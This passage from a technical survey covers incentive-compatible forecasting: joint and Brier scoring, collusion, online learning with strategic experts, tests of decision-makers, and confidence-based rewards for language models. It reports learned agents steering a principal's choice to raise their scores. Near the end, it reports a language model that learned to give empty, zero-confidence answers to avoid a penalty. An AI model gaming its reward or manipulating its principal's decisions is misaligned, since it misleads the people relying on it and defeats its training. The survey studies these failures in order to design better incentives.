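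Joint scoring also doesn't require the principal to divide by the selection probability. When its rivals are honest, an honest agent expects a payment of zero from every action, so it has no reason to change the selection probabilities. With Brier scores, payments always lie between −1 and 1. But these limited payments still give an agent little reason to be honest about an action that is unlikely to be chosen. If the runner-up is chosen with probability 0.02, misstating the probability of its outcome by 0.1 lowers the agent's expected payment by 0.02 × 0.1², or 0.0002.

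Hudson tested joint scoring by training neural networks as agents in a simple environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. During training, the agents could learn to improve their scores by influencing the principal's choice. Without competition, an agent became very accurate about the actions the principal took, but its average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's utility stopped rising when this average accuracy began to fall. With zero-sum training, average accuracy and utility both kept improving.

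In a second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to steer. When two different forecasts from this network competed during training, the steering disappeared faster and more thoroughly than when forecasts couldn't influence the choice. The results barely changed when the principal averaged the forecasts, when the Brier score replaced the log score, or when more than two agents competed.

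### Dividing the work instead

Oesterheld has pointed out that if two agents have the same information, the principal can also divide the work between them. The first agent recommends an action and receives shares in the result, so it wants the best action. The second forecasts that action's outcomes and receives an ordinary proper score, and it can't affect which action the principal takes. The principal gets the best action and an honest forecast of its full outcome distribution, which it couldn't strictly elicit from a single agent. This scheme works even if the agents have different beliefs, but it doesn't pool what they know.

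Hudson objects to payment in shares because the principal has to specify its utility function. Oesterheld replies that the principal only needs to value the outcome that happens. Under joint scoring, the principal has to compare whole probability distributions, which may be harder. Agents also have an incentive to look for actions whose forecasts will impress the principal, whether or not the outcomes would be good.

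Joint scoring has a clear advantage for principals who don't maximise expected utility. A company might prefer to choose between two towns by tossing a coin. No payment could make a sole agent recommend the toss, but with joint scoring the company can treat it as another action, get honest forecasts for it, and choose it.

### Agents who know different things

Hudson's theorems assume that every agent knows the true outcome probabilities for every action. Without this assumption, agents can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose agents A and B both know that action 1 has a 0.8 chance of success. Action 2 is equally likely to have a 0.7 chance or a 0.1 chance, and only A knows which. B's honest forecast for action 2 is the average, 0.4.

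If action 2's true chance of success is 0.7 and both agents are honest, the principal takes action 1 and A earns nothing. If A instead reports slightly more than 0.8 for action 2, the principal takes action 2, and A expects to earn about 0.3² − 0.1², or 0.08. The principal's chance of success falls to 0.7. This is the same manipulation as in the sequential market, with B's forecast in place of the old public forecast.

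B can protect itself by reporting 0.7 for action 2, which is the action's chance of success in the cases where A would want the principal to take it. A then gains nothing by exaggerating, and the principal correctly takes action 1. However, B has reported the chance of success given selection instead of its belief about the action. Hudson leaves the general case of unequal information open. The experiments with two different competing forecasts are encouraging, but both forecasts came from the same network.

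Unequal information also makes agents harder to recruit. An agent that knows less than its rivals expects to lose money and will stay away unless the principal pays it a fee. Grainger and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Milgrom and Stokey that rational agents won't trade at all in a zero-sum market.

### Collusion

Agents who care only about their scores can't gain as a group by colluding under joint scoring, because their payments always add up to zero. But they can also all tell the same lie without losing anything. Suppose two agents own land where the company would build its solar plant. They know that solar has a 0.5 chance of making a profit and wind has a 0.6 chance. If both report 0.49 for wind, the company builds solar, both earn zero from their scores, and their land gains value.

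Either agent could deviate by reporting 0.6 for wind, which would earn it 0.11², or about 0.012. If the solar plant would raise the value of its land by more than that, the agent will keep lying even without an agreement. If the gain is smaller, the agents need to trust each other or find a way to punish defection. Under weighted Brier rewards, the same lie would reduce each agent's reward by 0.012 even if they both told it.

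Agents who hold shares in the result have less reason to collude against the principal, because as a group they still want the principal to take the best action. But in the scheme with private evidence, part of each agent's payment rewards it for predicting the others' reports, so the agents could agree on their reports in advance and predict them perfectly. Giving each agent only a fixed number of shares would remove this temptation, but the principal would no longer get a strictly honest forecast of the result.

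*Collusion and Delegated Expertise* considers a principal who needs two pieces of evidence about a project and can pay one agent to gather both or two agents to gather one each. It finds that two agents serve the principal better if nobody can collude, but a single agent is better if the agents can make side deals with each other and with the principal.

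## Many rounds in which agents compete to be selected

An agent may care more about being asked again than about the payment for one forecast. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, describe a forecasting agency that hires one forecaster for each event and pays a fixed fee, say $1,000, for researching it. The others report nothing and are paid nothing. The fee doesn't depend on the forecast, so the only reward for accuracy is a better chance of being hired next time. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point to a similar incentive at FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls. It published scores for the pollsters, and those with better scores tended to have more influence on its forecasts.

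The agency has bandit feedback, but the hidden quantity is now how well the forecasters it passed over would have done, rather than the outcome of an untaken action. Everyone sees whether each event happens, and the agency's choice of forecaster doesn't affect it.

### Why ordinary learning rules invite misreporting

In each of T rounds, the principal selects one of K agents, adopts its forecast q, and suffers the Brier loss (x − q)². Each agent has a weight that determines its chance of selection, and the principal updates the weights after each outcome. The principal wants low regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single agent in hindsight. A myopic agent here wants only to maximise its chance of selection in the next round.

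Suppose for now that the principal sees every agent's forecast. A standard learning rule multiplies each agent's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is a small step size, and then divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. Even when the loss is the Brier loss, which is proper, this division can give an agent a reason to lie.

Freeman and colleagues give an example in which one agent believes an event has a 0.5 chance and all the others report 0. With three agents, equal weights and a step size of 1/2, the two rivals lose half their weight if the event happens and none if it doesn't. The first agent's own weight therefore has more effect on its share of the total when the event happens, so it gains more from being accurate in that case. Its best report is about 0.53 instead of 0.5, which raises its expected chance of selection from 0.3855 to 0.3857.

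Freeman and colleagues remove the division. Their Weighted-Score Update sets

new weight = old weight × [1 − η(own loss − average loss)],

where the average uses the old weights. Agents who beat the average gain exactly what the others lose, so the weights still add up to 1. An agent with weight w can change its new weight only through the term −ηw(1 − w) × own loss, because it controls neither w nor its rivals' losses. Its expected new weight is therefore highest when its expected loss is lowest, and since the loss is proper, that happens when it is honest. In the example, reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the agent's expected loss by 0.01 and lowers its expected weight by about 0.001.

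The rule comes from a betting scheme in which agents stake money on their accuracy relative to each other. Here each agent stakes a fraction η of its weight. If agents staked all of it, a good agent could lose so much weight on one bad forecast that it would take too long to recover.

The proof that regret stays low uses the fact that no weight can exceed 1. The best agent starts with a weight of 1/K, and each round multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the agent beat the average. The agent can't keep beating the average by a wide margin, because its weight would eventually pass 1. Taking logarithms gives a regret limit of (ln K)/η + ηT. With the best step size η, the limit is 2√(T ln K). For ten agents and 10,000 rounds, that is about 304, or 0.03 per round.

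### Seeing only the selected forecast

An agency that hires one forecaster per event can't compute everyone's loss. Freeman and colleagues estimate the losses by inverse-probability weighting, which divides the hired forecaster's loss by their chance of being hired and counts every other forecaster's loss as zero. The estimates can be so large that the update produces a negative weight. The agency therefore hires a forecaster at random, with equal chances, in a fraction γ of rounds. With K forecasters, each then has at least a γ/K chance of being hired, which limits the estimates.

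Suppose agent A has weight 0.6 and agent B has weight 0.4, with η = 0.05 and γ = 0.2. A's chance of selection is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.58, and B's is 0.42. A believes the event has a 0.7 chance, B believes it has a 0.4 chance, and both report honestly.

| Selected agent and outcome | Loss | Estimated loss | A's new weight | A's next chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, event happens | 0.09 | 0.155 | 0.598 | 0.579 |
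| A, event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.845 | 0.590 | 0.572 |
| B, event happens | 0.36 | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
| B, event doesn't happen | 0.16 | 0.381 | 0.605 | 0.584 |

A loses weight whenever the principal selects it, even after a good forecast, because the principal treats B's unseen loss as zero. A gains weight when the principal selects B. Averaged over which agent the principal selects, the change in A's weight is 0.012 × (B's loss − A's loss), the same as if the principal saw both forecasts.

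Once selected, A expects a loss of 0.21 if it honestly reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9. A's new weight is 0.6 − 0.012 × loss/0.58, so exaggerating lowers its expected weight by about 0.0008. The random selections don't weaken this conclusion, because A can't influence them.

The limit on regret now has three main parts. Random selection costs up to γT. Learning slowly costs (ln K)/η. The noise in the estimates costs ηKT/γ, because estimates can be as large as K/γ. Reducing any one of these costs increases another, and the best compromise gives

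2(4T)^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3).

For ten agents and a million rounds, this is about 143,000, compared with about 3,000 when the principal sees every forecast. The regret of standard bandit rules, which assume honest agents, grows only as √T. If the number of rounds increases a thousandfold, √T grows about 32-fold and T^(2/3) grows 100-fold.

Freeman and colleagues tested their rules on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 people forecast all 267 games. The rule that uses only the selected forecast did slightly worse than EXP3, a standard bandit rule, and much better than its theoretical bound. However, every rule received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison omits any harm from dishonest forecasts that EXP3 might encourage.

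### Whether honesty makes learning slower

Those results left open whether a tighter proof could improve the T^(2/3) rate. Mortazavi and colleagues show that for this rule it could not. In their example, agent 1 has a loss of 1 and agent 2 a loss of 0 for the first 1% of rounds, and then they swap losses for the remaining rounds. Agent 1 is the better agent overall, but its weight falls almost to zero early on. The principal then selects it only in the random rounds, and divides its losses by a very small probability.

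The resulting large estimates slow its recovery. If one round lowers an agent's weight by 10% and another raises it by 10%, the weight ends up 1% lower, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. Noise that averages to zero therefore still shrinks a weight over time, and larger swings shrink it faster. EXP3 avoids this by multiplying weights by exponentials, so equal and opposite changes cancel (e^(−0.1) × e^(0.1) = 1). But its update isn't linear in the loss, so it doesn't guarantee honesty.

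Mortazavi and colleagues prove that regret in this example is at least a constant times the sum of 1/η, ηT/γ and γT, unless η is so small or γ so large that regret is high for simpler reasons. The three terms multiply to T² whatever η and γ the principal chooses, so at least one of them must be T^(2/3) or more. The researchers leave open whether another honest rule could do better, though they see little room to design one.

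Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that a small change is enough. Before dividing a loss by the agent's chance of selection, the principal multiplies it by

1 − η/(chance of selection).

In the example with A and B, this discount reduces B's loss by 12%. It would halve the loss of an agent with the minimum 0.1 chance of selection. The discount offsets the weight that rarely selected agents lose to noise. Since the principal knows the discount before the agent reports, the update remains linear in the loss and honest reporting is still best. Regret falls to the order of √(KT ln K).

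They also found a rule that needs no inverse-probability weighting. The principal charges the selected agent its actual loss, and then gives every agent a credit proportional to its own weight, so that the weights still add up to 1. Suppose it selects A, whose loss is 0.49. A's credit is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.49/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.339, and B's is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.49/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.226. With η = 0.05, the new weights are

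- A: 0.6 × [1 − 0.05(0.49 − 0.339)] = 0.5955
- B: 0.4 × [1 + 0.05 × 0.226] = 0.4045

An agent with a small weight is rarely charged, but it also gets small credits, so its weight still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. Regret under this rule is of order √(KT log T).

A third rule, by Zimmert and Marinov, has regret of order √(KT). This is the best possible order even when agents are always honest, so exact honesty doesn't slow the rate of learning for myopic agents. If the losses come from a fixed distribution with one clearly best agent, the rule's regret grows only as log T.

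A principal may not need exact honesty. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a result for Hedge, a standard rule with exponential updates, when the principal sees every forecast. Over T rounds, no agent has a reason to report a probability further than about 1/√T from its belief, so the largest lie an agent has reason to tell shrinks as T grows.

### Agents who look further ahead

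The linear update guarantees honesty only if agents care about nothing beyond the next round. Suppose two agents have equal weights under the Weighted-Score Update, with a step size of 1/2. Agent 1 believes today's event has probability 0.5, and its rival reports 0. Agent 1 also expects to forecast tomorrow's event perfectly while its rival gets it completely wrong, and agent 1 wants to be selected the day after.

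Tomorrow's gain will be proportional to w(1 − w), where w is agent 1's weight after today. This is largest at w = 1/2, and extra weight helps the agent less the more it already has. The agent therefore prefers a steadier weight to one that rises a lot if today's event happens and falls if it doesn't. Its best report is about 0.47, closer to its rival's forecast, but this raises its chance of selection by only about 0.0001 compared with reporting honestly. Freeman and colleagues also found only negligible gains from misreporting in their examples. They still proposed a different rule for such agents, based on lotteries, but could not prove that its regret was low.

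*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first rules with proven low regret and exact honesty for agents who look ahead. An agent may value selection in any future round as much as it likes, for example caring only about a prize after the last round. The paper's definition of incentive compatibility requires that, after any history and for each future round, an agent that plans to misreport even once before that round expects a strictly lower chance of selection in it than if it reported honestly throughout. Honesty then maximises the chance of selection in every future round, and therefore any weighted sum of those chances.

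When the principal sees every forecast, it selects an agent by lottery as follows:

1. For each past event, it draws one agent at random, with equal chances.
2. It gives that agent a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, using the agent's loss on that event.
3. It selects the agent with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.

The principal repeats all the draws in every round. An agent can never gain from an extra point, so it wants to minimise its chance of getting one from each event. This chance rises linearly with the agent's loss. If an agent believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, it has a 0.5525 chance of getting a point when drawn if it honestly reports 0.7, and a 0.5625 chance if it reports 0.9.

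Drawing only one agent for each event wastes information about the others, but it is needed to keep reports honest. If the principal drew points separately for every agent, the same outcome would affect both an agent's points and its rivals'. An agent would care more about avoiding a point in outcomes where its rivals were likely to avoid one too, so it would overstate the probability of those outcomes. Komiyama and colleagues prove that this can happen with only two agents and two rounds.

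Agents must also believe that different rounds are independent. Suppose an agent believes the chance of rain is 0.5, and its rival has forecast rain with near certainty. The agent also believes that if it rains, the rival will be unbeatable in every later round, and if it stays dry, the rival will keep failing. Today's forecast can then affect the agent's later chances only if it stays dry, so the agent reports a zero chance of rain. This resembles the problem with conditional markets, where traders forecast only for the cases in which their bets count.

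When the principal sees only the selected forecast, it explores in a random fraction ε of rounds, selecting an agent at random and recording that agent's loss. In all other rounds, it holds the lottery using only the recorded losses. Exploration adds at most εT to the regret, and with ε = (K/T)^(1/3), total regret is of order T^(2/3) K^(1/3) log T. Komiyama and colleagues knew of no earlier guarantee for agents who look ahead under bandit feedback, even for approximate honesty.

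For the incentive to work, the selected agent must not know whether the current round is for exploration, because its forecasts in other rounds don't affect later selections. The incentive can also be weak. With ten agents and 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.1, so each agent has a 0.01 chance of being selected for exploration in any round. An agent almost certain to win the lottery would be selected in nearly all of the remaining 90% of rounds, so only about 1% of its forecasts would affect later selections.

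The lowest orders of regret that these papers reach with exact honesty are:

| Agents | Principal sees every forecast | Principal sees only the selected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Care only about the next round | √(T ln K) | √(KT) |
| Look further ahead | √(KT) × log T | T^(2/3) K^(1/3) × log T |

Komiyama and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the powers of T and K in the bottom row can't be improved, at least for T in the bandit case. If the principal could pay for one extra randomly chosen forecast in each round, regret under bandit feedback would fall to the order of √(KT) × log T.

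### Judging a decision-maker against an adviser

Voters also choose whom to rely on, but they see less than the forecasting agency does. Neither the government nor the opposition has to state a probability, and when the government decides against the opposition's plan, nobody finds out how that plan would have turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) asks whether an observer can tell which is better informed, a decision-maker or an adviser. In the paper's model, one of them knows everything the other knows, plus extra information good enough to improve decisions.

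If both simply choose the action they think is best, the observer may be unable to tell. Suppose a safe action always pays 2 and a risky action pays either 1 or 3, so the risky action is better if its chance of paying 3 is above 1/2. The table shows two situations, each with three equally likely cases. Each pair gives the decision-maker's probability that the risky action pays 3, then the adviser's.

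| Decision-maker's choice | Adviser's recommendation | Beliefs if the adviser knows more | Beliefs if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.4; 0 | 0.4; 0.4 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.4; 0.8 | 0.4; 0.6 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.8; 0.8 | 0.8; 0.6 |

When they disagree, the adviser is right in the first situation and wrong in the second. But the decision-maker then takes the safe action, so the observer never sees whether the adviser was right. In both situations, the observer sees the same choices and recommendations equally often, and the risky action pays 3 in 80% of the cases where it is taken.

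Babichenko therefore assumes that both agents care only about being judged the better informed, and looks for a test that uses this motive. In a scoring test, the observer gives each round a score that depends on the choice, the recommendation and the observed payoff. The observer picks the decision-maker if the long-run average score is positive and the adviser if it is negative, with ties settled by a rule fixed in advance.

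### A test that works when both choose at once

If the decision-maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, a scoring test can always identify the better-informed agent, even if the available actions change from round to round. With two actions, the score is the payoff if the adviser recommended the action taken, and the negative of the payoff if it recommended the other. With n actions, the observer divides the negated payoff by n − 1. Ties go to the decision-maker. The decision-maker tries to match the adviser's choice, while the adviser tries to avoid a match.

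Suppose the safe and risky actions are the same as before, but the risky action's payoff is now equally likely to be 1 or 3. If only the decision-maker knows that payoff, it can take the risky action with probability 2/5 when the payoff is 3 and 2/3 when it is 1. The average score is then zero whatever the adviser recommends, so the decision-maker wins on the tie. For example, when the risky action's payoff is 3, recommending it gives 2/5 × 3 − 3/5 × 2 = 0.

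If only the adviser knows the payoff, the decision-maker can't adjust its probabilities. Suppose the decision-maker tosses a coin. The adviser can recommend the worse action, so that mismatches occur when the decision-maker gets the higher payoff, and the average score is then −0.5. The decision-maker could take the risky action 40% of the time, but the adviser could still hold it to an average of −0.4. The adviser wins, as it should, but it may have to give bad advice to do so.

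Babichenko also gives a version for a fixed number of rounds, T. The adviser wins only if the total score is below −T^(3/4), which allows for some bad luck. For 10,000 rounds, the threshold is −1,000, and the adviser in the example could expect a total of about −4,000.

### Why the test rewards bad decisions

The same test can make a decision-maker avoid an action that everyone knows is better. Suppose action 1 always yields 9 and action 2 always yields 1. If the decision-maker always took action 1, the adviser would recommend action 2 every time, and the score would be −9 in every round. To guarantee an average score of zero, the decision-maker must limit action 1 to 10% of rounds, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The public then gets an average of 1.8 per round instead of 9.

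Other scores would avoid this particular waste, but no scoring test can avoid the problem in general. If both agents have the same information and do the best they can, the average score must be zero. If it favoured the decision-maker, the decision-maker would still win against an adviser who very occasionally knew more. The same argument applies if the score favours the adviser.

The decision-maker must also behave differently depending on which action is best. If one strategy guaranteed a tie in both cases, an ignorant decision-maker could use it and tie with an adviser who knew the best action. (This assumes that ties go to the decision-maker, but a similar argument works if they go to the adviser.)

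However, expected scores change only gradually as beliefs change. If the decision-maker had a strict incentive to always take the safe action when it was slightly better, it would still have that incentive when the risky action became slightly better. So the decision-maker has to randomise between the actions whatever its beliefs are, and the probability of each action can shift only gradually as those beliefs change.

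This limits how well it can serve the public. With one safe and one risky action, Babichenko shows that the odds of taking the safe action must be a weighted average of positive numbers, one for each possible risky payoff, where the weights are the payoffs' probabilities. Suppose the safe action pays 100 and the risky one pays either 1 or 1,000,000. If the risky action is certain to pay 1, the decision-maker should take the safe one, so suppose the odds are then 9 to 1. Now give the risky action a 1% chance of paying 1,000,000. It is worth about 100 times as much as the safe action, but the odds of taking the safe action are still at least 0.99 × 9, or 8.91 to 1. The decision-maker therefore takes the risky action at most about 10% of the time.

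Lower odds would help in the second case but hurt in the first, and even odds are the best compromise. Babichenko proves that with two actions, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed agent can guarantee more than half the welfare the decision-maker could achieve by trying to serve the public, and tossing a coin guarantees half without any information.

### When one side moves first

Babichenko proves that no scoring test can identify the better-informed agent in general if either agent sees the other's choice before making its own, as a political opposition usually does. Under any test that might work, even without any information, the second agent can guarantee an average score of zero by responding to the first agent's choice. Ties therefore can't go to the second agent, or it would win even when it knew less. A further argument, based on the unseen payoffs of untaken actions,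 shows that ties can't go to the first agent either.

There is an exception when one action is safe and the adviser moves first, as when a manager receives a recommendation on each new project and then accepts or rejects it. The score is zero if the decision-maker takes the safe action. If it takes the risky one, the score is how much worse the adviser's recommendation turned out than the alternative, which is negative if the recommendation was better. The adviser wins ties. A better-informed adviser can recommend the best action every time, so the decision-maker can't show that the advice is bad on average. A better-informed decision-maker can take the risky action exactly when it knows the adviser is wrong.

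But this test can also encourage very bad decisions. Suppose the safe action pays 2, and the risky one has a 60% chance of paying 3 and otherwise pays 1. An adviser with no further information recommends the risky action. A decision-maker who knows what the risky action will pay scores highest by taking it only when it will pay 1, because that proves the adviser wrong. The public then gets an average of 1.6, the lowest possible, when the decision-maker could have used the same knowledge to get it 2.6.

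If the decision-maker moves first, no scoring test works, even with a safe action. An adviser may know that a rejected project would have succeeded but cannot prove it, because the observer never sees the result.

### Testing only now and then

Scoring tests do so much harm partly because they treat every round alike. When both sides choose simultaneously, Babichenko suggests applying the test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds are tests. The observer also promises that, with a small probability ε, the final verdict will depend on the public's payoffs instead of the test, which gives the decision-maker a reason to serve the public in the other rounds. The observer then identifies the better-informed agent with probability at least 1 − ε, and the bad decisions in test rounds have no effect on the long-run average.

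This doesn't help when the decision-maker moves first. Suppose the risky action is equally likely to pay 1 or 3, the safe one pays 2, and the decision-maker has a signal about the risky payoff that is right 75% of the time. The adviser either knows nothing, or sees the same signal and also learns the true risky payoff whenever the signal is bad. If the decision-maker always takes the action it thinks best, it takes the safe one after every bad signal, so the informed adviser's extra knowledge concerns only payoffs that the observer never sees. An ignorant adviser can see the decision-maker's choice and imitate what an informed adviser would have said. No test that leads the decision-maker to choose well can distinguish the two advisers.

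The decision-maker and the adviser could both reveal much more by also making forecasts. Babichenko suggests asking each for the expected payoff of the action the decision-maker takes, and picking whoever has the smaller average squared error. If the adviser doesn't know which action that will be, it gives a forecast for each action. A decision-maker who knows less than the adviser could hide this by always taking a safe action whose payoff everyone can forecast, so ties should go to the adviser. A decision-maker who knows more can break the tie by taking an action it can forecast better than the adviser. That action may not be the best one for the public, so the observer still needs to reward good payoffs.

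## What learning agents do under these rewards

The incentive results assume that each agent finds the report with the highest expected payment. An agent that learns by trial and error may not find it, so it may miss a lie that would raise its expected payment. Simulations, language-model training and experiments with people provide some evidence of what agents do in practice.

### Learning in a market with two urns

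Wang and Pfeiffer simulate a principal who wants to choose a red urn from two urns. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one third in a blue urn. Each round starts with new public forecasts equal to the true prior probability that each urn is red. The agents each privately draw one ball from either urn and take turns revising the forecasts. The principal then takes the urn with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and sees the colour of only the urn it took. It pays each agent the difference between the log scores of the agent's forecast and the previous forecast for that urn, divided by the probability of selecting that urn.

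The agents calculate in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). An agent's forecast for each urn is a weighted sum of six numbers: how many red and blue balls it drew from each urn, and the two forecasts it received. It uses separate weights for each urn. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a red urn as from a blue one, so an honest agent adds log 2, or 0.69, to its log odds for the urn it drew from after a red ball, and subtracts 0.69 after a blue one. It doesn't change its forecast for the other urn.

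The agents start with random weights and don't know this rule. They learn by a policy-gradient method, which adds a little noise to each report and then shifts the weights towards the variations that earned more reward.

With random choice and weighted scores, the agents learned to report honestly. Wang and Pfeiffer ran markets with 3, 5, 9 and 15 balls and compared the final forecasts with the Bayesian posterior, the probability that correctly combines the prior with every ball drawn. The mean squared error fell close to zero, whether each ball went to a different agent or a single agent saw them all. The single agent needed more rounds to learn as the number of balls grew, but the market did not. The principal still got a red urn less often than it could have, because it took the urn with the lower forecast one time in ten.

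This agrees with the theory, but the task was easy. Twelve weights are enough to express the honest strategy exactly, and each agent reports only once per round, so it can't mislead the others and then collect the reward for correcting them.

### Why learning can miss a profitable lie

Wang and Pfeiffer also ran the market under the max rule, where a sole agent can gain by steering the choice towards the urn it knows something about. In most runs, the agent still learned to be honest. In the others, it reported honestly on the urn it had drawn from but understated the probability for the other urn after drawing a red ball. It never learned to do the same after drawing a blue ball, although that lie can also increase its reward.

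Suppose the public forecasts are 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.75 for urn 2, and the agent draws a ball from urn 1. If the agent reports honestly, the principal takes urn 2 and the agent earns nothing, because it has not changed the forecast for urn 2. The table shows the agent's expected reward from understating urn 2's probability, using natural logarithms.

| | Red ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast for urn 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
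| Forecast for urn 2 that makes the principal take urn 1 | Below 2/3 | Below 1/3 |
| Expected payment if the lie is large enough | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Expected payment if the lie falls just short | −0.016 | −0.363 |

A successful lie is worth the same in both cases. But a lie that is too small to succeed leaves urn 2 ranked first with a false forecast, and the error lowers the agent's reward. Policy-gradient learning compares a strategy only with others close to it. Every small step from honesty towards the lie lowers the agent's reward, and the loss it would have to go through to reach the lie is about 22 times as large after a blue ball. Whether an agent ends up lying therefore depends on its initial weights.

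These agents also can't lie selectively. After a red ball from urn 1, an agent changes urn 2's log odds by the same amount whether or not this affects the choice, so the lie makes its reports less accurate in many rounds where lying brings no benefit. A more flexible agent could lie only when it benefits from doing so. Hudson's neural networks, trained without competition, learned to steer the principal. The honesty of most agents in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations is therefore weak evidence that the max rule is safe with more capable learners. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that methods that search more widely could find the best lies but would need much more computation.

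### Why the first agent exaggerates

With three agents and the max rule, the first agent learned to overstate both urns' chances of being red. It exaggerated most after a red ball but also did so after a blue one. The later agents learned to correct this, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under random choice. But the first agent earned far more than the other two, while all three earned similar amounts under random choice with weighted scores.

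The first agent exaggerates because the later agents' information affects which urn the principal takes. Suppose both public forecasts are 0.5 and the first agent knows nothing more. A second agent then draws a ball from an urn picked at random, sees through any exaggeration by the first, and reports honestly. The principal takes urn 1 in two equally likely cases:

- The ball is red and came from urn 1, which then has a 2/3 chance of being red.
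- The ball is blue and came from urn 2, which leaves urn 1 with a 1/2 chance.

Each urn is therefore red in 7/12 of the cases where the principal takes it. The first agent does best by reporting 7/12 for both urns, which earns it 0.014 on average even though it has no information. As in conditional markets, it is forecasting how likely an urn is to be red given that the principal takes it. With weighted scores, an agent with nothing to add could expect to earn at most zero.

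The exaggeration hardly affects the principal's choices in these simulations. It mainly moves money from the later agents to the first, because the market's total payment depends only on the opening and final forecasts. In a real market, agents who expected this might wait for someone else to provide the information, or compete to trade first.

### Language models that state their confidence

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and training makes the responses that earn higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a mistake.

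Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

x − (x − q)²,

where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is the payment that Othman and Sandholm proposed in 2010, although Damani and colleagues don't cite them. The model's answer is the recommended action, and its confidence is the forecast for that action. The trainer knows the right answer and could check forecasts for other answers too, but with so many possible answers it would be impractical to ask for them all.

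Damani and colleagues also consider a general reward, λx − S(q, x), with a bonus of λ for a correct answer and a proper penalty S. They prove that the model has an incentive to give the answer most likely to be correct exactly when

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ

for every probability p. This is the same condition as for a sole agent who recommends an action, that success must never pay less than failure. The thresholds are the same too. The Brier penalty needs a bonus of at least 1, and no finite bonus is enough for the log penalty.

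Damani and colleagues describe their result as applying to bounded scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and credits the Brier score's boundedness with stopping models from giving deliberately wrong answers. But boundedness is not enough without the bonus, because the plain Brier reward is also bounded and still encourages bad recommendations.

The score also doesn't have to be bounded, because the condition limits only how much more the model can earn by being wrong than by being right. Suppose the model earns q for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected reward is q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = p, and the expected reward for an honest report rises with p. The model therefore has the right incentives, even though there is no limit to how much reward it can lose through a confident mistake.

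### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it requires facts from two of them. The researchers removed one or both of these two paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. They tested the models on HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present, and on six other sets of questions about facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

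| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

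On HotpotQA, the Brier penalty greatly improved calibration and barely changed accuracy. The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had assigned 100% probability to every answer.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 62.1% would have no calibration error and an average Brier penalty of 0.235. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, so its confidence does distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not very well.

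Other training runs gave similar results. On mathematics problems, adding the penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy changed from 72.9% to 72.7%. For two other models trained on HotpotQA, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It cut the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

The improvement comes mainly from the reward. Asking the model trained only on correctness to discuss its doubts before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without such a discussion.

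These experiments test something slightly different from the theorem that a model maximises its reward by reporting what it believes. Wang and Pfeiffer could calculate what an honest agent should report after each draw. For a language model, nobody knows what confidence its information justifies on a particular question, so researchers can only compare its reports with how often it is right. A model can also look well calibrated by accident. In one common-sense test, all the models got about 90% of the questions right, so the model that was always highly confident appeared well calibrated.

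The theorem also covers only questions for which the model receives a reward. It doesn't establish how well calibrated a model will be on new kinds of question, where the calibration error remained at 0.21. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to such questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### When wrong answers pay

Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier penalty without the bonus, starting from the model that was already right 63% of the time. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which incur no penalty. The theory predicts this for a sole agent under a plain Brier reward. A correct answer with full confidence would have earned just as much, but the model can always give a wrong answer and can't always find a correct one.

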